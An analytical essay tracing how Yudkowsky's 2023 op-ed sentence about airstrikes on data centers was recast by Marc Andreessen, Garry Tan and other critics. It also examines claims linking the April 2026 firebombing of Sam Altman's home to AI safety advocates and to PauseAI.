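Careful readers could still work out what Yudkowsky meant. In *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy* ("x-risk" means existential risk), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum late on 30 March, before the denial, titotal (2023) found the nuclear-risk sentence vague. It made sense to titotal only as a threat to bomb data centers in countries with nuclear weapons, and titotal promised a correction if that was wrong. That reading was right, so the objections in the post applied to the real proposal. The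 post describes a hypothetical in which China's president gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or have Silicon Valley's data centers bombed. By titotal's estimate, the chance of the Americans giving in was under 1 percent, and they would more likely speed up their research and hide the data centers. In Yudkowsky's plan a large coalition would make the threat, but titotal thought a nuclear power that refused to join would react in much the same way.

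Sympathetic readers also shortened the sentence, in ways that made it sound milder than the headlines did. One commenter took the "rogue" data center to belong to a reckless private group, perhaps terrorists trying to end the world, and another pointed out that such a group would still be on some country's territory. Below titotal's post, a reader complained that people were making too much of the op-ed, because Yudkowsky was "just talking about the enforcement mechanism for a treaty". The LessWrong commenter who worried about "unilaterally bomb data centers" wanted people to hear instead that a coalition would enforce a treaty, much as with nuclear and biological weapons. Like the headlines, all three versions leave out that other countries would bomb even a country that had never signed the treaty.

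## How investors and accelerationists used it against AI safety advocates

Two months after Solana's column, Marc Andreessen, a far better-known investor, used the airstrike sentence against everyone who fears extinction by AI. Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape in the 1990s and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where Casado works. Andreessen (2023) wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that "true believers in killer AI" were arguing for restrictions that began with outlawing the technology and went "all the way up to military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". A few lines later he described their position as "already calling for physical violence", and soon after brought up the Manson Family.

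The airstrikes take up very little of Andreessen's essay, which came out on 6 June and runs to nearly 7,000 words. Most of it is about the good he expects AI to do and about jobs, inequality and censorship. Fortune's headline writers chose other phrases. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'*, reported on publication day that he wanted people to stop "freaking out", and the headline of Gordon (2023), in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*, describes him as attacking "doomers". The Free Press, an online newspaper, republished the essay as *AI Will Save the World*. Some of its readers must have first read about the airstrikes there, in half a sentence that treated them as a known fact about people who worry about AI.

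### One range, three links

Andreessen linked to three different sources for the ban, the airstrikes and nuclear war, though his wording reads like a description of a single program. The link for the ban seems to be a New York Times story of 29 March about the pause letter, whose signatories had asked for a six-month pause. For the airstrikes he linked the op-ed, and for nuclear war he linked a post on the economics blog MishTalk about "lunatics" who are willing to risk one. Yudkowsky had asked nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange, so the blogger's insult was closer to the op-ed than Andreessen's claim that people were arguing for nuclear war itself.

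He attributed all of this to "these actors". He had just described them as believers who were getting enormous media coverage, some of them "actual innovators of the technology", and had linked to a report on Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, had left Google that spring and was warning about the technology, but he had not called for any bombing. The passage doesn't name Yudkowsky, so a reader who doesn't click through can't tell that the airstrikes come from a single article by him.

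### From one author to a movement

Andreessen generalized from Yudkowsky to "these actors" without showing either that many of them agreed with Yudkowsky about airstrikes or that their belief in the danger commits them to agreeing.

By June 2023, there was plenty of evidence that agreement with Yudkowsky's plan was not widespread. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum had attacked it within hours, and the pause letter's signatories had asked for far less. In May, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, AI leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement warning of the "risk of extinction from AI". Their companies train models in the kind of data center that the moratorium would close, so they probably didn't want anyone to bomb one.

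The literary scholar Alan Jacobs annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay. Next to the mention of airstrikes, he wrote that Yudkowsky is "scarcely a typical critic of AI" and is "about as out-there as you can get", and he pointed out that a few lines later Andreessen treated this extreme view as the critics' position. Jacobs was himself critical of Yudkowsky, whom he called "pretty weird", and saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from Point Nine, a venture capital firm that backs AI startups, makes a similar complaint. It endorses everything Andreessen wrote about the benefits of AI but objects that he grouped the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell with Yudkowsky.

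The other possibility is that the belief itself leads to airstrikes, whether or not the believers admit it. Solana had argued something similar when he wrote that most doomers can't mean what they say, since they aren't acting on it. In Andreessen's account, believers argue that because people like him can't rule out a catastrophe, everyone must adopt a precautionary stance that "may require large amounts of physical violence and death". If that were their reasoning, anyone who put the danger above zero would have to accept that stance.

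But Yudkowsky is willing to risk a war because he thinks everyone's death is the most likely result of building superhuman AI, not just a possible one. Someone who puts the danger at 1 percent doesn't have to accept that risk, and Andreessen was describing people with both estimates and everything in between.

He then widened the group further by using "doomer" for people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and for people who expect AI to take jobs. He listed the "AI ethicist" beside the "AI safety expert" as someone paid to be a doomer, although many people who study AI's present harms dislike talk of extinction, as the Vice writer did. He also told readers that "AI alignment" was the term used by people worried about harm to society, as opposed to those who think AI will literally kill everyone, even though alignment was Yudkowsky's own field.

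Andreessen aimed his warning about the "thought police" at people who want to control what chatbots may say. Jacobs remarked that Yudkowsky "ain't exactly woke" and doubted that those people had much to do with AI safety advocates like him. Gordon's headline mentions both the thought police and doomers, which makes them look like one group.

### From a condition to a cult

Andreessen left out the condition in Yudkowsky's sentence. He presented airstrikes as a restriction on AI, like a ban, without mentioning a treaty or a country that hadn't signed it. That would be a fair summary only if being willing to do something in certain circumstances meant wanting it done, which it usually doesn't. A person can support NATO's promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all while hoping that nobody ever has to keep it. Andreessen could fairly have criticized Yudkowsky for wanting governments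 to threaten airstrikes.

He then said that the believers' position "is already calling for physical violence". A few sentences earlier, he had said that their stance "may require" violence. He gave no new evidence between the two statements.

An airstrike is physical violence, so Yudkowsky has little reason to object to the term. Andreessen also wrote "military airstrikes", which made the role of governments clearer than Futurism's "bombing" did. But "physical violence" doesn't specify who commits it, and his examples a few paragraphs later are the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family. Cults, he wrote, have trouble staying on the right side of a line that "ultimately leads to violence and death". Members of the Manson Family killed people themselves. Andreessen's argument shifts from military force to violence by cult members, and the vagueness of "physical violence" makes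 that shift possible.

Andreessen also used the supposed call for violence as his excuse for discussing motives. Earlier in the essay he had promised to consider his opponents' arguments "on their merits", since impugning their motives wasn't enough. Now he said their position was so unscientific, extreme and violent that he would question their motives, which he "would normally not do". This assumes that an extreme proposal is evidence of a hidden motive. It could just as well be evidence of sincerity, and Andreessen had already said of the same people, "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it".

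Andreessen offered three motives for warning about AI. He thought some people who build AI warn about it to boast, and quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's jibe that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the development of the atomic bomb, was confessing guilt "to claim credit for the sin". This can't explain the airstrike sentence, because Yudkowsky wasn't building AI and wanted everyone else to stop. Andreessen said other people are paid to be alarmed. Jacobs followed one of his links about such people and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI as well as their concerns. Andreessen's own firm invests in AI companies, so he is also badly placed to discount other people's opinions because of who pays them.

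Andreessen's last explanation was that fear of AI had become a cult. This at least allows for sincere belief in the danger, and he offered some evidence by linking to a first-person account on LessWrong of life around Yudkowsky's institute. Such accounts may be evidence about a small community in the San Francisco Bay Area, but they aren't evidence about Hinton. Andreessen also called the cult's written material "creative and fascinating", with a link that apparently went to Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, so he used Yudkowsky as his example of both the movement's violence and its writing.

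Andreessen copied Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of society is coming, and added his own examples in brackets to show that the pattern was old. The definition says believers think only dramatic events can change the world, and after "dramatic events" he inserted "AI bans, airstrikes on datacenters, nuclear strikes on unregulated AI".

Andreessen's mention of nuclear strikes is new. Earlier in the essay he had written "nuclear war", which could mean a war that the other side starts. The op-ed doesn't propose nuclear strikes, and by June more than two months had passed since Yudkowsky denied proposing them. Andreessen gave no source for the phrase. He may have picked it up from the merged story then circulating, or drawn the inference himself.

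Andreessen's bracketed additions don't fit the definition of millenarianism very well either. Millenarians expect dramatic events to bring about the transformation, but in his version the transformation is the arrival of AI and the dramatic events are supposed to prevent it. He lists AI bans twice, as a dramatic event and as the purified world that follows. Filled in this loosely, the definition could cover a campaign against leaded petrol. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Eliciting responses to Marc Andreessen's Why AI Will Save the World* also objects to his analysis of millenarianism and to his "underhanded insults".

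Jacobs thought that Andreessen had not answered whether AI would kill everyone and had "just called names". This is a little unfair, because Andreessen made two arguments before he turned to motives. He said that AI is math and code, without the drives that evolution gives to animals, and that his opponents offer no testable hypothesis. A program doesn't need an animal's drives to pursue a goal, as chess programs show, but the complaint about testing is harder to answer, since Yudkowsky thinks that nobody would survive the decisive test. His opponents' support for airstrikes would not strengthen either argument.

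### What can be said for Andreessen

The op-ed Andreessen used ran in one of the best-known magazines in the world. Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, had proposed the policy under his own name, so opponents could fairly quote it and ask his colleagues where they stood. Some colleagues, including Bensinger, supported him. Much of the criticism from Yudkowsky's own side appeared on forums that Andreessen's readers had probably never visited.

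The wording can also be defended, because "a variety of" restrictions "ranging from" one thing to another doesn't strictly mean that every believer wants all of them. If a newspaper wrote that environmentalists want everything from recycling bins to population control, few readers would conclude that everyone who wants recycling bins wants population control. Andreessen linked to the op-ed, so readers could quickly find the full sentence, which Solana's title doesn't let them do.

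These points would justify a sentence such as "One of the founders of AI safety wants governments to be ready to bomb data centers, and I'd like to know who agrees with him," which would have been just as short and nearly as damaging. But a few lines later, Andreessen stopped mentioning the range of things believers want and wrote of a single position that was calling for violence. These points don't justify that, because the most extreme demand isn't one that all believers share.

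### The interviews

Andreessen spent much of that June talking about the essay. Casado interviewed him for their firm's podcast in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). The firm had an obvious interest in legislation. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he told the technology analyst Ben Thompson that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, Brussels and other capitals, and he couldn't let the demands for regulation go on. Fortune took its headline from the remark in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the* (Shin, 2023).

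Andreessen never brought up airstrikes in his long conversation with Thompson. He was still harsh, comparing the mood to witch burnings and the rise of Nazism and describing the people he calls doomers as an apocalyptic movement, utopianism turned upside down. But Thompson, who mostly agreed with him, kept asking about the danger itself. Andreessen imagined an AI more intelligent than people but with no will of its own, and Thompson wondered whether this separated intelligence from goals just as the doomers do. He also asked for a test that could change Andreessen's mind. Andreessen replied that he'd worry if an AI hired a hitman to kill him. The airstrike sentence, which had served in the essay to excuse an attack on people's motives, would not have helped him answer these questions.

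Airstrikes seem to have come up in Marc Andreessen's interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. TwinMind's *Marc Andreessen*, a machine-written summary of the three-hour episode, lists concern about military airstrikes on data centers among the opening topics, along with Andreessen's claim that policies against AI risk would do "extraordinary damage". The summary is too brief to show whether he blamed one person or many.

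Andreessen's comments on John von Neumann in the same conversation make a useful comparison. In a clip from it, Lex Clips' *John von Neumann wanted to start World War III* (2023), he described von Neumann, a founder of computer science, as a hero of his and Fridman's. He said von Neumann wanted the United States to launch a nuclear first strike on the Soviet Union before it could build an atomic bomb, because he considered a third world war inevitable. Andreessen didn't approve of the proposal, and he suggested that it might belong with "the crazy people on the right". He thought it showed that scientists have terrible judgment about the use of their inventions.

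He attributed the proposal to von Neumann alone, whom he had quoted approvingly against Oppenheimer in the essay. He didn't conclude that computer scientists were calling for violence, or that von Neumann's admirers, himself included, had joined a cult. Yudkowsky's colleagues could likewise ask not to be blamed for what Yudkowsky wrote.

### A route through philosophy

Haldar also blames a whole movement for Yudkowsky's proposal, but he gives a reason, which Andreessen hadn't. *AI doomers will doom us*, the script of an undated video by Haldar, begins, "The AI doomers are everywhere, and they want to start blowing up stuff", though Yudkowsky is the only person Haldar mentions who proposed blowing anything up. According to Haldar, the movement grew out of longtermism, the view that people who might live in the distant future should count heavily in decisions made now.

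Haldar uses the estimate in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that the reachable universe could hold about 10^58 future minds. He writes that a billion deaths today are "not even significant" by comparison. If all those possible minds count as much as living people, sacrificing a billion lives would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10^49, and a person who reasons this way could justify practically anything.

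The op-ed doesn't depend on reasoning of this kind, because Yudkowsky's case for a strike can work even if future people don't matter morally. Haldar could have made more of Yudkowsky's deleted tweet, in which Yudkowsky treated a catastrophe as tolerable if the survivors might still reach the stars. That standard does put the far future ahead of most people now living. But Bostrom wrote neither the tweet nor the op-ed, and sharing a philosophy with Yudkowsky doesn't make him responsible for them. People who accept that future people matter can still disagree about how likely extinction is and whether bombing would prevent it.

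Haldar also changes Yudkowsky's target from a data center to a laboratory, where researchers work. He ends by praising the biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed to limit their own DNA experiments, "certainly without advocating for airstriking labs".

Haldar's best argument doesn't depend on the airstrikes. He argues that to enforce the moratorium at home, governments would have to look inside every data center, make chips that report on their owners, watch the factories that produce them and perhaps outlaw encryption. Enforcement could begin with less than this, because a GPU cluster big enough to matter is a huge building with a huge electricity bill, and inspectors could find it without reading anyone's files. But Yudkowsky wanted the cap on computing power to come down as algorithms improved, so inspectors would have to look at smaller and smaller computers, with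 no obvious point at which to stop. Bombing got the headlines, although far more people would live under that kind of inspection than would ever live near a rogue data center.

### Accelerationists and the charge of murder

Accelerationists had been fighting AI safety advocates well before the op-ed appeared. According to The New Atlantis, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022, ten months before the op-ed, and chose the name as a jab at effective altruism. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, who had worked on machine learning at a large technology company. Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator, were among the better-known people who took an interest in e/acc, and both later joined the arguments of April 2026 about AI safety and violence.

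The magazine's long and fairly sympathetic account, by Nadia Asparouhova, names AI safety as one of e/acc's chief adversaries but doesn't mention airstrikes. It doesn't survey what anonymous accounts posted, but the founders' grievances in it are about fear and bureaucracy, which they thought had made engineers ashamed of building things. Another pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord, even supported work on alignment, under the name of "reliability engineering", while wanting "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". The airstrike line is a convenient argument against safety advocates, but people who already regard caution as cowardice don't need it to oppose them.

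People friendly to each camp could see that its most excitable members were winning support for the other side. The musician Grimes, who moves in the same circles as e/acc's founders, warned them in March 2023 that they were "freaking people out" and driving those people to agitate for regulation. Later that month, jacquesthibs had a similar worry about the op-ed.

In October 2023 Andreessen published a second manifesto, this time about technology in general. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes from the manifesto's list of bad ideas, which includes "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". The manifesto describes these as part of a sixty-year campaign against technology and life. The list covers many more people than the group his June essay called a cult, including hospital risk managers, whose work has nothing to do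 with airstrikes.

Andreessen also made a new charge of violence. According to 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, he wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Slowing AI may well lead to deaths if AI turns out to cure diseases as he expects. But murder requires intent to kill, and a legislator who delays a medical product to test it doesn't intend to kill the patients. If causing deaths through a mistaken policy were murder, a developer with good intentions whose AI killed people would be a murderer too, and AI safety advocates could use the word as freely as Andreessen did.

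The new charge could be used against many more people than the airstrike sentence, because it covered anyone who wanted to slow AI down, even with a six-month pause. It also carried the danger Solana had seen in Yudkowsky's warnings, since someone who believes regulators are murdering people has much the same reason to stop them by force as someone who believes engineers are.

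## How it was used to describe AI safety as violent extremism

People other than investors also used the airstrike sentence as evidence about a whole movement. The philosopher Émile Torres, who once belonged to longtermist circles and now criticizes them, cited it as a sign that the movement's beliefs could justify mass harm. In April 2026, after somebody threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home, the investor Garry Tan used it to argue that those beliefs had produced the attacker. The sentence is fair evidence for Torres's worry, which is about what powerful people might do, but poor evidence for Tan's accusation. Nothing known about the suspect's writings suggests that he had the op-ed in mind, and what prosecutors say he did is not what the op-ed proposed.

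### Critics outside the industry

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and several related beliefs under the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that people who hold these beliefs expect technology to lead to either paradise or extinction, and that when the stakes are that large, almost any harm in the present can seem justified. Torres was already making this case against longtermism before 2023 and could now point to the op-ed as an example, though Yudkowsky's deleted tweet about survivors was a better one.

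Torres and Gebru have very different aims from the investors. Andreessen's 2023 essay brought up airstrikes to discredit people asking for regulation. Torres and Gebru think nobody should be trying to build AGI, and they group accelerationists with AI safety advocates because both promise a paradise. If the airstrike sentence discredits Yudkowsky in their eyes, it doesn't improve their view of Andreessen.

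Torres also reasoned differently from Andreessen, who inferred a violent movement from one alarming demand. Torres started from a theory about how the movement values lives and used the demand to show where the theory leads. The op-ed gives that theory only modest support, since its case for a strike doesn't depend on future people. But Torres was worried about the right kind of danger, because Yudkowsky's proposal was for governments, which can carry out airstrikes. A government that believed both his forecast and his policy could kill a great many people by mistake.

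### The attacks of April 2026

At about 3:45 a.m. on Friday, 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an exterior gate. The authorities say he was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old who had come from Texas intending to kill Altman, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Rodriguez reports that less than an hour later he allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. Police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene and a lighter, and nobody was hurt.

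He was also carrying a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction". According to the FBI's complaint, quoted in Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, he had written in it about killing Altman and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors.

The state charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder and attempted arson. Federal prosecutors added charges of trying to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. At the first state hearing, on 14 April, the judge called him a danger to the public and kept him in jail, as Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reports. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May.

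In June the police were looking for a possible accomplice. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the lead as a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout for him. A housekeeper had also found a gun in a room registered to him. None of this connects the woman to any campaign against AI.

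The most recent hearing to make the news took place on 8 July. Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis qualifies him for diversion, which can send a defendant to treatment instead of trial, but that the defense wasn't pursuing it for the time being. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

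Prosecutors and the defense explain the attack differently. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said Moreno-Gama wanted to kill Altman for his work on AI, and cited his writings. Ward told the court that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis, according to Courthouse News. Both explanations could be true. His long posts about extinction date from January to March, so the writing and the treatment overlapped, and someone with psychosis can still act on an idea he got from other people. But if he was psychotic, it would be harder to call his reasoning the natural result of that idea.

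Commentators usually mentioned a second attack alongside this one. Shortly after midnight on 6 April, somebody fired 13 rounds into the home of Indianapolis city council member Ron Gibson and left a note reading "No Data Centers" under the doormat. Gibson had just backed a data center in his district. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) notes that the police had released nothing about a suspect or a motive, and that residents who fight such projects mostly complain about noise and power bills. A Princeton University research group had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers.

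The note's resemblance to Futurism's old headline about bombing data centers is probably a coincidence. Yudkowsky objected to anyone training very powerful AI anywhere on Earth, while a person who shoots at a local politician after a vote on a building in the neighborhood more likely objects to the building.

A third incident may have been unrelated to AI. On Sunday, 12 April, police arrested two people on suspicion of firing a gun near Altman's home, and early reports called it a second attack on him. *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News the next morning that the incident had no connection to Altman.

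### Who got the blame

Altman himself first suggested, on his blog hours after the firebombing, that a critical magazine profile of him had helped to cause it. Mother Jones' *After the attack on Sam Altman's home* (2026) calls this implication unsubstantiated. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that Altman had described the profile as "incendiary" but soon withdrew the word, calling it a bad choice at the end of a tough day.

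By Sunday the suspect's online posts were known and the blame had moved to AI safety advocates. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a technology investor, wrote on X that "the doomers" should take a serious look at "what they have helped incite". The post, as The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes it, doesn't mention airstrikes, the op-ed or Yudkowsky. Doocy had also not mentioned the airstrike sentence when he brought up the op-ed at a White House briefing three years earlier.

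thezvi, a blogger on the safety side, lists a post by Andreessen among the implicit calls for violence against AI safety advocates or for jailing them over what they had said. thezvi links to the post without quoting it, so this is an opponent's description of it. thezvi also criticizes someone at the White House, perhaps Krishnan, for treating a statement about what AI would do as incitement.

Others were vaguer. Jenkins asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied publicly that it was bad to lump all critics together as "doomers" and to suggest they shouldn't voice their concerns. According to Duffy, Wolfe viewed Lehane's remarks more favorably after reading them in full.

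If warning people that AI might kill everyone is incitement, leaders of the AI companies have incited people against themselves, because they have given the same warning. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column by a journalist whose fiancé works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

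The airstrike sentence doesn't have this drawback. Altman never proposed bombing anything, so an opponent who wants to blame Yudkowsky's camp and not the companies has good reason to quote the sentence.

### Tan's article

In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, Y Combinator president Tan (2026) calls the firebombing, the Indianapolis shooting and an earlier threat to OpenAI's staff "the predictable endpoint of a specific ideology". Tan describes Yudkowsky as its intellectual figurehead and writes that Yudkowsky "called for airstrikes on data centers" and considered the risk of a nuclear exchange preferable to letting a training run finish.

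The first half of this repeats the Futurism headline. The second half is close to the op-ed, and Tan, unlike Andreessen, didn't turn the risk of a nuclear exchange into a plan for nuclear strikes. But he carelessly overstated the op-ed's forecast. He quoted it in full, including the words "the most likely result", and then told his readers that Yudkowsky had meant "Not probably. Not maybe."

Near the end he repeated the line about airstrikes on data centers, said it had real-world consequences, and attributed the attacks to it by writing that a 20-year-old "took those words at face value". But anyone who took the op-ed at face value would conclude that an alliance of states should be ready to bomb a data center in a country outside its treaty. Moreno-Gama, if the charges are true, attacked a man's house and then an office, neither of which the airstrike sentence covers.

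Tan had better evidence than this. He quotes a spokesperson for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, as saying on camera that people should walk to the labs "and burn them down", and a leader of the campaign group PauseAI as saying that a researcher at Anthropic "deserves whatever is coming to her". Another group, Stop AI, had accused OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone". Tan gives little context for these remarks, but they target companies and private individuals, as the attack did. A young man looking for permission to commit arson could find it much more easily in these remarks than in a proposal about treaties.

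Some AI safety advocates partly agreed with him. thezvi urged them to stop calling people at AI companies murderers and to stop saying that the labs had brought violence on themselves, even if they believed it. (Andreessen had used similar language in his second manifesto, where he called preventable deaths "a form of murder".) But thezvi thought it entirely acceptable to say that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, because that is a claim about cause and effect, not an accusation of a crime.

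Tan also concluded that Yudkowsky's restraint was "strategic, not moral", because when a journalist asked him why he wasn't attacking data centers himself, he answered that it wouldn't stop AI. A single answer is thin support for that conclusion. thezvi says people on the safety side dwell on ineffectiveness because nearly everyone already accepts that such violence is immoral, and calls this kind of inference perhaps the worst argument in the dispute. Yudkowsky published his own essay on the subject the same month.

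Tan then turned to money, as Andreessen had in 2023. He wrote that donors had put more than a billion dollars into warnings about extinction, and that organizations that depend on such donations will never announce that things look fine. He may be partly right, but his own firm invests in startups, many of which build on AI, so his income depends on AI appearing safe.

### The op-ed without its airstrikes

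Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* makes a similar argument. It mentions the op-ed by title but doesn't quote the airstrike sentence. Its writer counts the Sunday gunshot as a second attempt on Altman, which OpenAI denied. He asks what people who expect extinction will do "if democracy proves too slow" and says that none of the movement's prominent figures has answered. He concludes that their ideology has "no logical ceiling on justified action".

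This is an odd complaint to make about Yudkowsky, who had written in TIME that governments should use force if persuasion fails and somebody builds the machines anyway. The op-ed doesn't say what readers should do if their own government ignores the danger, and Dossier's question is about those readers. But if Dossier's writer had considered the airstrike sentence, they would have had to notice that Yudkowsky left the use of force to states.

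Alexander Campbell's essay about the attack is titled *The "Rational" Conclusion*, apparently a play on "rationalist", the usual name for the community around LessWrong. The title implies that the community's reasoning leads to violence. Most of the April articles conflated the question of whether belief in extinction commits a person to violence with the separate question of whether it motivated this suspect.

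Similar attacks appeared on X in replies to AI safety advocates, some of which thezvi collected. One told Yudkowsky that he had already said it would be moral to "nuke other countries", so the merged story about nuclear strikes was still circulating three years after he denied it. Another asked Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, why she didn't go and "bomb a data center" if stopping AI was so important. Elmore hadn't written the op-ed, but by 2026 the 2023 headline's accusation that Yudkowsky wanted data centers bombed had become a taunt against one of his allies.

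### What the suspect had read

Reporters have quoted from Moreno-Gama's messages on PauseAI's server, his six long Substack posts, an exchange he had with the hosts of a podcast, a memoir he wrote for a college English class and the document he was carrying. Tan went through much of this material looking for links to Yudkowsky. None of the quoted passages mentions the op-ed, airstrikes, a treaty or the bombing of data centers.

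Tan did find that Moreno-Gama recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, to others on the server four months before the attack. Moreno-Gama had probably read at least some of it. The book also argues for an international halt to the most dangerous AI work, with military strikes by governments as a last resort, so he may have come across the policy there. The op-ed came out when he was 16 or 17, about a year before he joined PauseAI's server.

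He shared Yudkowsky's forecast. In January he called extinction by AI "nearly certain" and wrote, "We must deal with the threat first and ask questions later." The warnings of people like Yudkowsky very likely influenced him, but the evidence suggests that his inspiration came from sources other than the airstrike sentence.

On Discord, the chat platform where PauseAI has its server, he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. He talked with the podcast's hosts about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. That case is a much closer model for the attack than anything in TIME, because both involve a young man accused of targeting a chief executive as the representative of a system he blamed for many deaths.

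The Decoder prints extracts from one of the Substack posts, "A Eulogy for Man". In it he blamed "a few insecure men at the top" for the decision to build AI, praised a figure willing to kill for his ideas, whom he called the Warrior, and asked his readers to follow that spirit. The op-ed contains no such figure. Yudkowsky accused the leaders of AI labs of recklessness, but he wanted governments to act.

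This argument relies on what the published pages of the document don't mention, so an unpublished page could overturn it. Unless one does, Tan's statement that the suspect took "those words" at face value is a guess.

### A weaker claim that is harder to dismiss

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, blamed Yudkowsky without relying on the airstrike sentence. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports her argument that nobody should be shocked if a person does something drastic after hearing prominent people insist that the end is near. She argued that apocalyptic talk can radicalize anxious young followers "even without explicit calls for violence". She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to grasp how little time is left, but acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence in it.

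Her account fits Moreno-Gama better than Tan's does, since his posts are full of talk about extinction and never mention treaties. It is also nearly impossible to refute, because any attack by a frightened person would confirm it. A great many people have heard that AI may kill everyone, some of them from Altman, and almost none have attacked anybody. The warning may be part of the explanation, but something else must explain why Moreno-Gama attacked when the others didn't. The defense says it was psychosis.

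Even if Weiss-Blatt is right, it isn't obvious what those giving the warnings should do. A doctor who believes a drug is killing patients should say so carefully, and can't be expected to keep quiet because a patient's son might attack the manufacturer. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, took a sensible position. He thought it was inappropriate to blame AI safety advocates for the attack, but accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme acts, and said that preventing this had to be a continuing effort.

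### His place in PauseAI

Tan's charge against the movement depends partly on how close the suspect was to it. Under the heading "He Wasn't a Lone Wolf", Tan describes Moreno-Gama as a PauseAI member with six community roles. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined a public server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It also says he had no role in the group, took part in no campaigns, attended no events and got no support from it.

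The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A "role" on Discord is a label on a username, and many servers let members choose their own to show where they live or which topics interest them, so a member could have six roles without having a job in the organization. Tan later calls them "credentialed community roles", which makes them sound like appointments, but he gives no evidence that anyone appointed Moreno-Gama to anything. Elmore, whose American organization is separate from the global group, told Goldman that Moreno-Gama hadn't got far enough in the sign-up process to have an official role.

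PauseAI has an interest in making the connection look small. But anyone who kept a copy of the server can easily check its number, and Dossier, which is critical of the group, repeats the figure.

They also disagree about moderation. In December 2025 Moreno-Gama wrote on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI says that its moderators flagged one of his messages as ambiguous and warned him. The Decoder reports a warning that calling for violence would lead to a ban. Tan doesn't mention the warning, but says that moderators had deleted another member's post complaining about violent talk on the server. PauseAI's statement doesn't address that accusation.

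Tan also wrote that PauseAI deleted the suspect's messages after the attack. The group confirms that a moderator began deleting them as part of the usual process for banning someone, and says that others stopped the deletion when they realized the police might need the messages.

Stop AI says Moreno-Gama had also joined its forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" When the answer was yes, he stopped posting. If that account is accurate, he went to the movement looking for a place to discuss violence and didn't find one, which is hard to reconcile with Tan's claim that the movement gave him his entire worldview.

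The case of Sam Kirchner is more damaging because he co-founded and helped run Stop AI, so he can't be described as a stranger on a public server. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to its offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing the following April.

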